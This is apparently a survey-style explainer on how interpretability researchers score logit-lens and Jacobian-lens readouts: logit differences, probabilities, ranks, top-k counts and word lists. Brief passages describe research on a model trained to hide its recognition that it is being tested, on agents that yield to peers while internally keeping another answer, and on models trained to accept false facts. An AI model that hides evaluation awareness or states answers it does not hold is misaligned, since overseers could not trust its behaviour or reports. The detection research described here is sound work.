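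Bhattacharjee and Lee encountered this gap in GPT-2 small. They estimated each head's contribution to a logit difference with a simplified calculation that feeds every head the raw token vectors. Across 20 prompts, the estimates for head 5 in layer 3 correlated at about −0.70 with the model's actual logit differences, which they took as a sign that this head consistently shifts the model away from the right answer. But on a prompt about cows where GPT-2 wrongly gave "omnivores" a higher logit than "herbivores", removing the head changed the logit difference only from −0.85 to −0.88. Removing a first-layer head, chosen as a control because its estimates predicted little, changed it to −1.72. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with 144 heads and 20 prompts, chance would produce one that strong in some head roughly one time in ten.

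### How much the choice matters

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested how the choice of measure affects a related task, which is to identify the prompt tokens an output depends on. The test used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 factual questions. For each token of the model's answer, Nguyen scored every prompt token with Integrated Gradients, a method that moves all the token vectors gradually from zero to their real values and adds up how sensitive the output is to each one along the way. Nguyen did this for the answer token's logit, log-probability and probability, then compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens.

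| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Shared among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The bottom row is surprising at first, because log-probability and probability always put the vocabulary in the same order. The explanation lies in their gradients:

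∇ ln p_a = ∇z_a − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

∇p_a = p_a ∇ ln p_a

The gradient of the answer's log-probability equals the gradient of its logit minus the average logit gradient over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A prompt word that raises the logits of all plausible answers equally therefore gets credit if we attribute the logit, but little if we attribute the log-probability. The gradient of the probability is the log-probability's gradient times p_a, the answer's probability. At a single point, this factor doesn't change how prompt words rank, but Integrated Gradients sums gradients over many points, and p_a gives far more weight to those where the answer is already likely.

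The study covers one method and one main model, and the method was unreliable on that model. The scores should add up to the total change in the output, but the typical error was between 47% and 121% of that change, depending on the number of steps. Nguyen traced most of this error to the model switching between its "experts" along the path. Some of the disagreement between measures could come from the same instability. The study also ranks prompt tokens rather than layers, so it doesn't establish how much the measures would disagree about layer 15.

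Earlier evidence comes from activation patching, which here means restoring part of a normal run inside a corrupted one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored MLP outputs while GPT-2 XL recalled facts about subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping in another subject, the effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens measured by probability, and 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token looked more important by probability and the middle tokens looked more important by logit difference.

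Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can miss components that lower the score of the right answer. In sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small has two known heads that do this to the correct name. The correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the threshold at about −0.027. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 on probability and was missed, while the logit difference detected both. With a stronger corruption, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability detected neither head.

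This happens because, under softmax, a small change in z_a changes p_a by about p_a(1 − p_a) times that amount, and this factor is close to zero whenever p_a is close to 0 or 1. In the Paris and Rome example, the same small change in the logit of "Paris" moves its probability about 20 times as much at layer 30 as at layer 10. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They argue that logit differences are closer to how a transformer works, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit but can't easily do the same to a probability.

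Recent studies have chosen logit-based measures for the same reason. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, the model gave "acceptable" answers a probability below 0.1 in 59% of cases. In that range, changes in probability are negligible but changes in log-odds remain visible. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several measures and chose an average logit difference, partly because the probability-based measures compressed the results.

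Zhang and Nanda's other argument is about specificity. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, it makes a name more likely to come next without favoring any particular name. The head doesn't change the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but it raises the probability of "Mary". Whether this counts in favor of the logit difference depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone asking when "Mary" becomes a likely output needs a measure that includes that head's effect.

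A patch can also raise its logit-difference score by damaging the model. Suppose the difference is +4 in the normal run and −4 in the corrupted run. Researchers usually report the share of this gap that a patch restores. A patch that breaks the model so that every token gets the same logit brings the difference to 0, which counts as (0 + 4) / 8, or 50% restored. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two candidates' logits or log-probabilities separately, though they still trust the logit difference most when measures conflict.

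*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) raises a different problem. When researchers cut a model down to the parts they think do a task, the reduced model can have a larger logit difference than the full one, so a high value doesn't mean the two models behave the same way. KL divergence penalizes any departure from the full model's output, but that includes changes unrelated to the task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the difference between the candidates' probabilities for cases where other tokens receive much of the probability, or where the amount the candidates receive varies widely between prompts.

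Probability is also better for comparing models, since the typical size of logits differs between them. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) compared 18 models using accuracy and the probability of the correct token, with the logit difference as a secondary check. Within a single model, the two kinds of measure can serve different purposes. Datta and colleagues used a logit difference to track how GPT-style models build up a preference for the correct letter count, and a probability gap to find where the final layers override that preference.

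*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) plots logits and probabilities at every layer for models answering multiple-choice questions. The plots show the score of each answer letter and the highest score of any other token. At layers where this other token scores above all the letters, B may already score higher than C, but neither is the model's top token.

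## Ranks and top-k counts

A token's rank is its place in the list of tokens sorted by score:

rank(a) = 1 + the number of tokens j with z_j > z_a

A rank of 1 means that no token scores higher. In GPT-2, the worst possible rank is 50,257. Ranks depend only on the order of the scores, so they are easy to compare across layers but don't show how far apart the scores are.

### From one rank to several measures

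| Measure | How to compute it | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rank over the vocabulary | 1 plus the number of tokens that score higher | How many tokens are ahead of this one? |
| Rank among candidates | The same count, within the candidates | Which of these answers is ahead? |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 / rank | How close is the token to first place? |
| Top-k membership | 1 if the rank is k or better, otherwise 0 | Is the token among the leaders? |
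| First crossing | The earliest layer with a rank of k or better | When does the token first join the leaders? |
| Last crossing | The earliest layer from which the rank stays at k or better | When does it join them for good? |
| pass@k | The share of target tokens that reach a rank of k or better at any layer | How often does the readout find the target at all? |

Suppose a token has ranks of 300, 40, 8, 1, 12, 3, 1 and 1 at the eight layers of a small model. It first enters the top ten at layer 3 and first reaches rank 1 at layer 4, but falls to 12 at layer 5. It stays in the top ten from layer 6 onward and at rank 1 from layer 7 onward. So "the layer where the token appears" could mean layer 3, 4, 6 or 7.

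*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports the first layer at which the token a model finally predicted reached rank 1, measured with the tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. In Pythia-6.9B's three-token factual answers, the first token took about 27 layers to reach rank 1, the second about 20 and the third about 12.

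A token can register a first crossing by passing the threshold at a single layer by chance. This matters most for words like "the", because early layers often rank very common tokens first whatever the prompt. But Gupta and colleagues found similar patterns with the last crossing, so brief early appearances can't fully explain them.

Whether a token ever enters the top k can depend on the choice of k. Shinde (2026), in *Density Field State Space Models*, tracked the rank of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" in a heavily compressed version of Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model. The rank got worse over the first 12 layers, improved rapidly between layers 15 and 31, and stayed between 2 and 5 from layer 35 to the last layer. "Paris" therefore never reaches rank 1, but it enters the top 5 by layer 35.

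The choice of k matters less in other cases. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) feeds models text split into single characters and checks whether the original words appear among the top k tokens at those positions. Raising k from 1 to 20 increased the share of words recovered but barely changed the layer where recovery began.

### pass@k and the area under its curve

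*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses pass@k to test whether a readout finds an intermediate concept that the model needs to reach its answer, such as "Mars" for the answer "red". The concept appears in neither the prompt nor the output. It counts as found if it is among the readout's top k tokens at any layer, at one token position chosen in advance.

To avoid depending on a single k, the paper plots pass@k against log k and takes the area under the curve, scaled so that a readout that always ranks the concept first scores 1. This area has a simple interpretation. Let K be the largest k on the plot and r the best rank that a target reaches at any layer. The target enters the count at k = r and stays in it up to K, so it contributes

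1 − ln r / ln K

or zero if r is larger than K. The area is the average of these contributions. (With only a few values of k on the plot, this is approximate.)

If K is 1,000, a best rank of 1 contributes 1, a rank of 10 contributes 0.67 and a rank of 100 contributes 0.33. Improving the best rank from 100 to 10 therefore adds as much as improving it from 10 to 1. If K is 50,257 instead, a best rank of 100 contributes 0.57, so areas from two papers are comparable only if both used the same K.

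### What ranks gain

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number changes logit differences and probabilities but not ranks, so ranks can be compared directly across layers with different logit scales.

Using ranks also removes most of the effect of normalization. RMSNorm divides the hidden state by its root mean square, which changes every token's score by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument for the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix first. If a layer writes a large vector into directions that W_U doesn't use, every logit shrinks but every rank stays the same.

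The argument doesn't fully carry over to GPT-2, because LayerNorm's learned offset adds an amount, positive or negative, to each token's score that doesn't shrink with the rest of the score. Suppose two tokens score 4 and 3 before the offset, which adds 0 to the first and 0.8 to the second. The first then leads by 4 to 3.8. If the hidden state's spread doubles without changing the part that W_U uses, the scores before the offset halve and the totals become 2 and 2.3, so the second token leads.

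Ranks can also resolve an ambiguity in probabilities. In the example with Paris and Rome, "Paris" had a probability of 0.007 at layer 10. With that probability, it could have been the top token or far behind another one, and its rank would show which.

### What ranks lose

A token with a probability of 0.49 ranks second if another token has 0.50. A token with a probability of 0.001 also ranks second if the top token has 0.998 and no other token has more than 0.001. Sampling would produce the 0.49 token about half the time and the 0.001 token about once in a thousand tries.

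*LLM Microscope* uses the output token's rank at each layer to help predict whether the model's answer is correct, on the grounds that rank indicates what the model is likely to generate more directly than probability does. This is true if the model always picks the top token, but not if it samples. The paper also records whether the token is in the top-p set, the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, a second-ranked token with probability 0.49 is in the set, but a second-ranked token is not if the top token has probability 0.998. Unlike rank, top-p membership depends on probabilities, so it can change when the logits are rescaled.

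A token can rank high and still have a tiny probability. When Shinde swapped hidden states between prompts about different countries, the relevant capitals had probabilities of only 0.001 to 0.01, in a model where capitals typically ended up ranked between third and fifth.

Ranks can also exaggerate small changes. Suppose " huge" has a logit of 10 and 39 near-synonyms and spelling variants, such as " enormous" and " Huge", each have a logit of 5. The exponentials of all other logits add up to e^9. " huge" ranks first with a probability of 0.61. At the next layer, the 39 variants rise to 10.1 and nothing else changes. " huge" falls to rank 40, even though its logit is the same and each token ahead of it is only about 11% more likely. The total probability of all 40 words rises from 0.77 to 0.99, but a reader who saw only the rank of " huge" could conclude that the readout had moved away from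 the idea of great size.

Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves ranks unchanged, but a readout that favors particular tokens can change them. If " Paris" scores 4 and " the" scores 3, adding 2 to " the" puts it first. The shared vector in GPT-Neo's token vectors can have this effect.

### Averaging ranks over prompts

Ranks over a whole vocabulary are highly skewed. Most may be below 50 while a few are in the thousands, so the choice of average can decide which layer looks best. Here are made-up ranks of the correct token for five prompts at three layers:

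| | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 18 | 900 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 19 | 5 | 400 |
| Prompt 3 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Prompt 4 | 21 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Prompt 5 | 22 | 5 | 600 |
| Mean rank | 20 | 583 | 206 |
| Median rank | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Layer 10 has the best mean rank, layer 15 the best median rank, and layer 20 the best mean reciprocal rank.

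The mean depends mostly on the worst cases. If the rank of 2,000 at layer 15 became 1,000, the mean would fall by 200, although the token would still be far from the top. The median does not depend on how bad the worst cases are. Mean reciprocal rank mostly reflects how often the token comes first, since moving from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5 to a prompt's score, while moving from rank 1,000 to rank 100 adds only 0.009.

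The best average depends on the purpose. Mean reciprocal rank suits a study of what the model would output at each layer, while the median better describes a typical prompt. The mean is risky when tokens are ranked against the whole vocabulary, but safer when they are ranked against a few candidates. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) averages the ranks of four answer options, which can only run from 1 to 4, so no single question can dominate. Random ordering would give an average of 2.5. Plotting the full distribution of ranks avoids having to choose an average, or at least shows how much the choice affects the results.

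### Best ranks and chance

In the table above, no layer puts the correct token in the top five on more than three of the five prompts. But if a prompt counts as a success when at least one of the three layers puts the correct token in the top five, the success rate is 100%. The improvement may be real, because different prompts may need different numbers of layers. However, checking three layers also gives each prompt more chances to succeed by luck.

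If a token has a probability q of reaching the top k in one reading, then its chance of doing so at least once in n independent readings is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A token ranked at random among GPT-2's vocabulary has about a 0.2% chance of being in the top 100. Over 48 layers, the chance that it appears there at least once rises to 9%. If the researcher also searches ten positions and accepts three forms of the word, there are 1,440 readings and the chance rises to 94%.

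This formula is only a rough guide. Neighboring layers give similar rankings, so they provide fewer independent chances than it assumes. On the other hand, common tokens rank far better than random ones. It is better to measure the chance rate directly, using control tokens:

1. For each target, choose a control token that is irrelevant to the prompt but about as common as the target. It should also have the same number of accepted word forms.
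2. Find the control's best rank over exactly the same layers and positions.
3. Subtract the controls' hit rate from the targets' hit rate.

If 62% of targets and 35% of controls reach the top 100, the evidence for a prompt-specific effect is the difference of 27 percentage points. The targets of other prompts are convenient controls. If each target serves as a control equally often, a bonus that certain tokens get on every prompt raises both hit rates about equally, so it mostly cancels out of the difference.

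*Silent Dissent* uses a version of this method to look for names in a model's hidden states. A name can consist of several words, so the study takes the best rank among the first tokens of the name's main words, leaving out generic ones such as "University". At each layer, it records whether that rank is in the top 100 and subtracts the same result for a control name. It then averages the differences over a range of layers fixed before the analysis, so the hit rate isn't inflated by searching for the best layer or by choosing the range after seeing the results.

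### Do the top tokens settle in order?

Ranks can also be used to study the tokens below first place. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) investigated what a model does after its top token stops changing. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, at 60,000 token positions from 100 news articles. For each of the top five places in the final ranking, they found the layer after which the token in that place no longer changed. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

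On average, first place settled earliest, then second, and so on through fifth. A score for how consistently this order held is computed over every pair of places that settled at a given position. A pair agrees with the order only if the higher place settled at an earlier layer, so ties count as disagreements. The score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, and ranges from −1 to 1.

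| Model | Average score | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, trained | 0.187 | 67% |
| GPT2-XL, random weights | 0.082 | 49% |
| ViT-L/16, an image classifier | 0.149 | 59% |
| Whisper-large, a speech recognizer | 0.210 | 64% |

For a single position, a score of 0.187 would mean that about 59% of pairs were in the expected order. The tendency has many exceptions, although counting ties as disagreements lowers the score. In 1,000 random shuffles of the settling layers, the average score for trained GPT2-XL never reached the real average.

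Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model performs a series of separate tasks, choosing the top-ranked token, then the second-ranked, and so on. A simple classifier identified the current task from a hidden state with 91% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. They also moved hidden states between positions where the model predicted the same token but settled on it at different layers. The prediction often settled immediately at the new position when the hidden state came from a layer where the top token had already settled, but almost never when it came from an earlier layer.

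These results don't require separate tasks. A hidden state from after the settling layer already puts the right token first, so we would expect the token to stay there when the state moves. The order in which places settle could also come from the gaps between scores. Suppose the top five logits are 12, 9, 8.2, 8.0 and 7.9. A layer that changes each logit by at most 0.3 can reorder the last three but can't affect the first two places. If the gaps are usually larger near the top, higher places will tend to settle first in any model whose scores gradually converge. The weaker ordering in a network with random weights fits this explanation, since that network has learned no tasks.

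The choice of data also favors the result. The analysis includes only positions where first place settled within the first 85% of layers, to leave enough layers for studying what comes next. It sets no similar limit on when the other places settled.

That restriction would matter even more for some newer models. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) measured when the top token settled in six open models with 7.6 to 21 billion parameters. In five of them, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, 85% of tokens settled in that last quarter and the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers, so the 85% limit would exclude about half of its tokens.

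The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where only 33% of tokens settled that late. It was the only one of the six models without further training after pretraining, but its text was also very repetitive, with only 45 distinct tokens in one run of 2,048. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the repetition may partly explain the early settling.

Hu also found that the distribution became concentrated on fewer tokens before the top token settled, and suggests that the distribution narrows first, then the top token settles, and then the runners-up do. The last step relies on the earlier study, because Hu measured settling only for the top token. Aravindan and Kejriwal offer some indirect support from multiple-choice questions, where the winning option's rank was more stable in later layers than the ranks of the other options.

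How early the second-ranked token settles gives some indication of whether it is correct. Lioubashevski and colleagues looked at cases where GPT2-XL's top token was wrong. They found that the second token was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it had not settled before the last layer.

### Which changes affect which measures

The table below compares rank-based measures with measures based on logits and probabilities. "Changes" means the value changes except in special cases. "May change" means it changes only if the edit moves a token past another or across a cutoff.

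| Measure | Add a constant to all logits | Multiply all logits by a positive number | Add an offset to one candidate | Alter unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of that candidate | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Logit difference | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Restricted probability | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Probability or log-probability | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
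| Entropy, or KL divergence from the final layer | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Top-p membership | Same | May change | May change | May change |
| Rank over the vocabulary, or reciprocal rank | Same | Same | May change | May change |
| Top-k membership, first or last crossing, or pass@k | Same | Same | May change | May change |
| Rank among candidates | Same | Same | May change | Same |

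## Which tokens to compare

The simplest way to compare two answers is to pick one token for each. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) does this to test what a language model recognizes in a picture. The model receives the picture as a grid of patches, and each patch is labeled with whichever token scores higher there, " dog" or " grass". Most answers are harder to match to a single token, because several tokens can stand for the same answer and many answers have no token of their own.

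### Spellings, synonyms and languages

The natural continuation is " Paris", with a leading space, if the prompt ends in "is", and "Paris", without the space, if it ends in an opening quotation mark. A researcher who tracks " Paris" after the quotation mark may record a low score even though the model is about to answer correctly. Capitalization causes the same problem, since " Yes", " yes" and " YES" can all be separate tokens.

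The form of the answer can also change from layer to layer. On one multilingual prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the logit lens shows "opposite", then "big" or "large", and then the model's output token. Tracking only the output token would miss the layers where the answer appears in English, and tracking only "big" would miss those where "large" ranks first. *The Latin Substrate* reports word pieces in Latin letters in the last ten layers, so a list of forms in one script can miss the same word in another.

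Two languages sometimes share a token. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applies the logit lens to prompts meant to elicit the same word in five languages, such as "They adopted a" and "Il a vu un" for "animal". English and French spell this word identically, so a high score for " animal" after the French prompt doesn't show which language the model is using.

### When the favored answer looks second

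Suppose that a readout at layer 20 gives these probabilities after a yes-or-no question:

| Form | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Leading space and capital | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Capital only | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Leading space only | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Comparing " Yes" with " No" gives a logit difference of ln(0.20 / 0.30), or about −0.41, in favor of no. Comparing the totals gives ln(0.50 / 0.40), or about +0.22, in favor of yes.

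Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem for models' final outputs in *Surface Form Competition*. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. The rarer spelling competed for probability with "United States" and all the other names for the same country.

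Their remedy was to divide an answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "? the answer is:". In logarithms, the score is

ln P(answer | question) − ln P(answer | neutral text)

A rare spelling has a low probability after both the prompt and the neutral text, so the subtraction mostly cancels the effect of its rarity. With the largest GPT-3, the subtraction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier science questions of ARC-Easy. A researcher can do the same at a middle layer by also measuring the token's probability after the neutral text at that layer.

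Competition between forms of the same answer can't always change which answer wins. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple test. The top listed answer stays on top if its lead over the runner-up is larger than the total probability outside the listed answers. For example, if the top answer has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, that answer would reach only 0.45.

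This test seldom helps at middle layers, where the candidates' combined probability is often small. If "Paris" has 0.007 and "Rome" has 0.0009, about 0.99 of the probability is on other tokens, and counting unlisted forms of either name could easily reverse the order.

Reducing the competition among spellings of the same answer doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. When Wiegreffe and colleagues put the answer choices in the prompt, the models gave those exact strings much more probability, but some models became substantially less accurate. So splitting the right answer's probability among spellings doesn't explain every wrong answer.

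### Remedies and their assumptions

| Score for an answer | How to compute it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over forms | ln Σ exp(z_a) over all its single-token forms | The list contains every important form and nothing with another meaning |
| Best form | The highest logit or best rank among the forms | One form is enough to represent the answer |
| First token | The logit or rank of the answer's opening token | No rival answer begins with the same token |
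| Mean log-probability | The average of ln p over the answer's tokens | Each token is equally good evidence of a preference |

Log-sum-exp combines the logits of an answer's tokens into a single value. Subtracting one answer's value from another's gives a logit difference between two sets of tokens. This difference equals the log of the ratio between the answers' total probabilities, because the sum over the vocabulary cancels as it does for single tokens.

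Its main weakness is that it depends on a list of forms for each answer. As Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, the full set of forms is rarely known. A longer list also gives an answer an advantage. If an early layer gives every listed token the same logit, an answer with eight forms scores higher than an answer with two by ln(8 / 2), or about 1.39, which is odds of four to one even though the layer has no preference. Using equally long lists removes this advantage, and subtracting the average difference on unrelated prompts also corrects for forms that usually score high.

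Taking the best form avoids adding up many weak scores, and it still works when synonyms swap ranks. If 39 near-synonyms overtake " huge", one of the 40 words still ranks first. But it doesn't fix the yes-or-no example, where " No" is the best form overall. Longer lists also have an advantage, because each extra form is another chance of a good rank.

### Answers longer than one token

Comparing only the first tokens takes little compute, but it can't distinguish candidates that share a first token. If " New York" and " New Delhi" both begin with " New", their logit difference is zero at every layer. Even when the first tokens differ, one may be ambiguous. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that "Black" could be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee".

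In that study, models given the prompt and the correct first token completed the intended phrase 89.9% of the time. Without context, the first token is a much weaker clue. The study split 500 single-token words in two (for example, "airport" into "air" and "port") and checked which whole word's direction in the hidden state was closest to the direction for the first piece. It was the right word in 29–58% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the directions for both pieces gave 23–67%. An average also ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

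Scoring the whole answer uses all its tokens in order. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, gives each option in a multiple-choice question the score

s = (1/n) Σ_t ln p(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where y_1 to y_n are the option's tokens. Eliasof uses this rule for the model's final output and for readings at intermediate layers.

The later terms need readings at other positions. The hidden state at the end of the prompt gives a distribution for the next token only. To score "osynthesis" after "phot", the model needs "phot" in its input. For each candidate, the procedure is therefore:

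1. Append the complete candidate to the prompt and run the model once.
2. At the chosen layer, read the last prompt position to get the log-probability of the first answer token.
3. Read the position of the first answer token to get the log-probability of the next one, and continue until the answer ends.
4. Average the results.

One run is enough because a position can't use information from tokens that come after it. But the later readings come from hidden states computed with part of the answer already in the input. They measure how well layer 15 continues "phot", not whether layer 15 favored "photosynthesis" at the end of the prompt.

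Averaging can also reverse a preference. Suppose answer A is one token with a log-probability of −2, while answer B has three tokens with log-probabilities of −4, −0.1 and −0.1. B has the better average, −1.4, because its last two tokens are easy to predict after the first. But B's total log-probability is −4.2, which makes it about nine times less likely than A. Adding without averaging favors shorter answers, since every extra token lowers the score.

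Neither rule is more accurate on every benchmark. For the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues found that averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC-Easy.

### Looking for a name by its words

*Silent Dissent* had to choose tokens for the names of countries, cities and universities. It tests whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent the reasoning behind their original answer. An agent completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", and scripted peers then all assert a wrong capital. If the agent switches to their answer, the paper checks whether "Spain" is still present in the agent's hidden state.

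The researchers had first tried multiple-choice questions, reading the letter of the agent's original answer at the point where it responds. To check this method, they told agents to report a particular letter regardless of their preference. The readout ranked the original letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, even though the agent's preference was known to differ from its report. They therefore switched from reading the answer to reading the unstated country, city or university that leads to it.

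For agents that had given in, the table shows how often the name reached the top 100, minus the rate for a control name. The Jacobian lens is a logit lens corrected for the average effect of later layers.

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Only a name's best-ranked main word counts, which is generous because one word can stand for the whole name. With "University" removed, a university's name is often just a place name, so a hit may reflect the place rather than the institution. The researchers also drop tokens that the name shares with other names in the same question, so that one word can't count for both sides. In one category, this excluded 23% of the names because they shared all their main words with the answer.

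The size of the effect depends heavily on the cutoff. Using the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100 reduces the result for Qwen3.5-4B from 0.85 to 0.12, and the other three models show no effect. The names rank higher than the controls but are seldom near the top of the list.

### Changing the word list

Some researchers want to detect an idea with no single correct wording, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its response when it recognizes a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then applied the Jacobian lens to the hidden state just before the model starts to reason to predict whether the symbol would appear.

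The study scored each word list by adding up the probabilities of its tokens, taking the logarithm and averaging it over layers 24 to 58. The smallest lists contain only spelling variants of one word, such as " evaluation", "evaluation" and " Evaluation". The study measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen response with the symbol scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.

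A readout based on earlier work by Anthropic scores the words "fictional" and "simulation" and uses 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "bicycle", as a control. The best readout scores a long list of evaluation words, including "test", "benchmark" and "graded", and subtracts the score of a list of deployment words, including "customer" and "production".

| Test set | "Fictional" and "simulation" | Evaluation minus deployment words |
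|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Both columns use the same model, lens and layers. They differ in the words and in what the readout subtracts, so the gain isn't due to vocabulary alone. Part of the gain may also be luck, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the winning readout from 22 on these same test sets. Still, that readout scored higher than the shorter list in 10 of 11 comparisons under other system prompts.

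The gain is largest on BBH, but it is also least informative there, because a word list could do well just by detecting the prompt format. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. On Triggers, even the better readout performs close to chance, and Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested is reliable.

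An incomplete word list is especially risky when the evidence is that the listed words rarely appear. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to accept false statements placed in a special part of the prompt. They then counted how often words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", including the Chinese terms that Qwen models tend to use, appeared in the Jacobian lens. The counts were low in the trained model and much higher in the original model given the same statements. The list can therefore detect disbelief in the original model, but the trained model could represent disbelief in words that aren't on the list.

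### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the Jacobian lens, also built a readout that gives a multi-token word its own direction. The ordinary lens could show "blackmail" only as "black", and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Averaging the lens's scores over a word's tokens didn't help.

The template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w:

1. Another model writes short passages that lead naturally to w and stop just before it, without using w earlier.
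2. The model under study reads these passages, and the researchers average its hidden states at the last position to get a vector μ_w for each layer.
3. They subtract the general average μ, which leaves what is distinctive about w.
4. They multiply by an inverse covariance matrix, which shrinks directions where hidden states vary a lot anyway.

The result is

t_w = (Σ + λI)^(−1) (μ_w − μ)

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Suppose there are two independent directions with variances of 100 and 1, and μ_w − μ is (5, 1). Ignoring λ, t_w is (0.05, 1). The difference of 5 counts for little because it is small compared with the usual variation in that direction. The score of w is then the dot product of t_w with the hidden state.

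Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 126 prompts where the model has to work out an unstated word of one to four tokens on the way to its answer. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token words but got much worse as the number of tokens increased. The template lens performed about equally well at every length.

They also used the directions to change the model's answers. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" direction for the "Beethoven" direction changed this to "German", but swapping the first-token directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not. Over 112 pairs of concepts, swaps with the template lens worked about as often for multi-token words as for single-token words, while swaps with the Jacobian lens worked less often for multi-token words.

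The method's directions come from passages where w is the next word, so it sometimes shows the final answer at early layers instead of the intermediate word. It also doesn't predict the next word very well. At the last layer, the word the model went on to produce was in the top ten only 67% of the time, even when counting only words on the list. Some words ranked high in many unrelated texts, and the researchers simply removed them. Adding a word to the list takes a few hundred runs of the model, and the lens can't find words that aren't on it.

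*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* later tested the template lens on 2,400 prompts with five open models. On average, the right phrase reached the top ten at some layer for 21.7% of prompts. The study's own method has the model propose phrases from the leading first tokens, then scores each phrase against the hidden state. This method put the right phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when it started from a related lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the proposals, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, so most failures occurred because the model never proposed the right phrase.

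## The tuned lens and the bias towards common tokens

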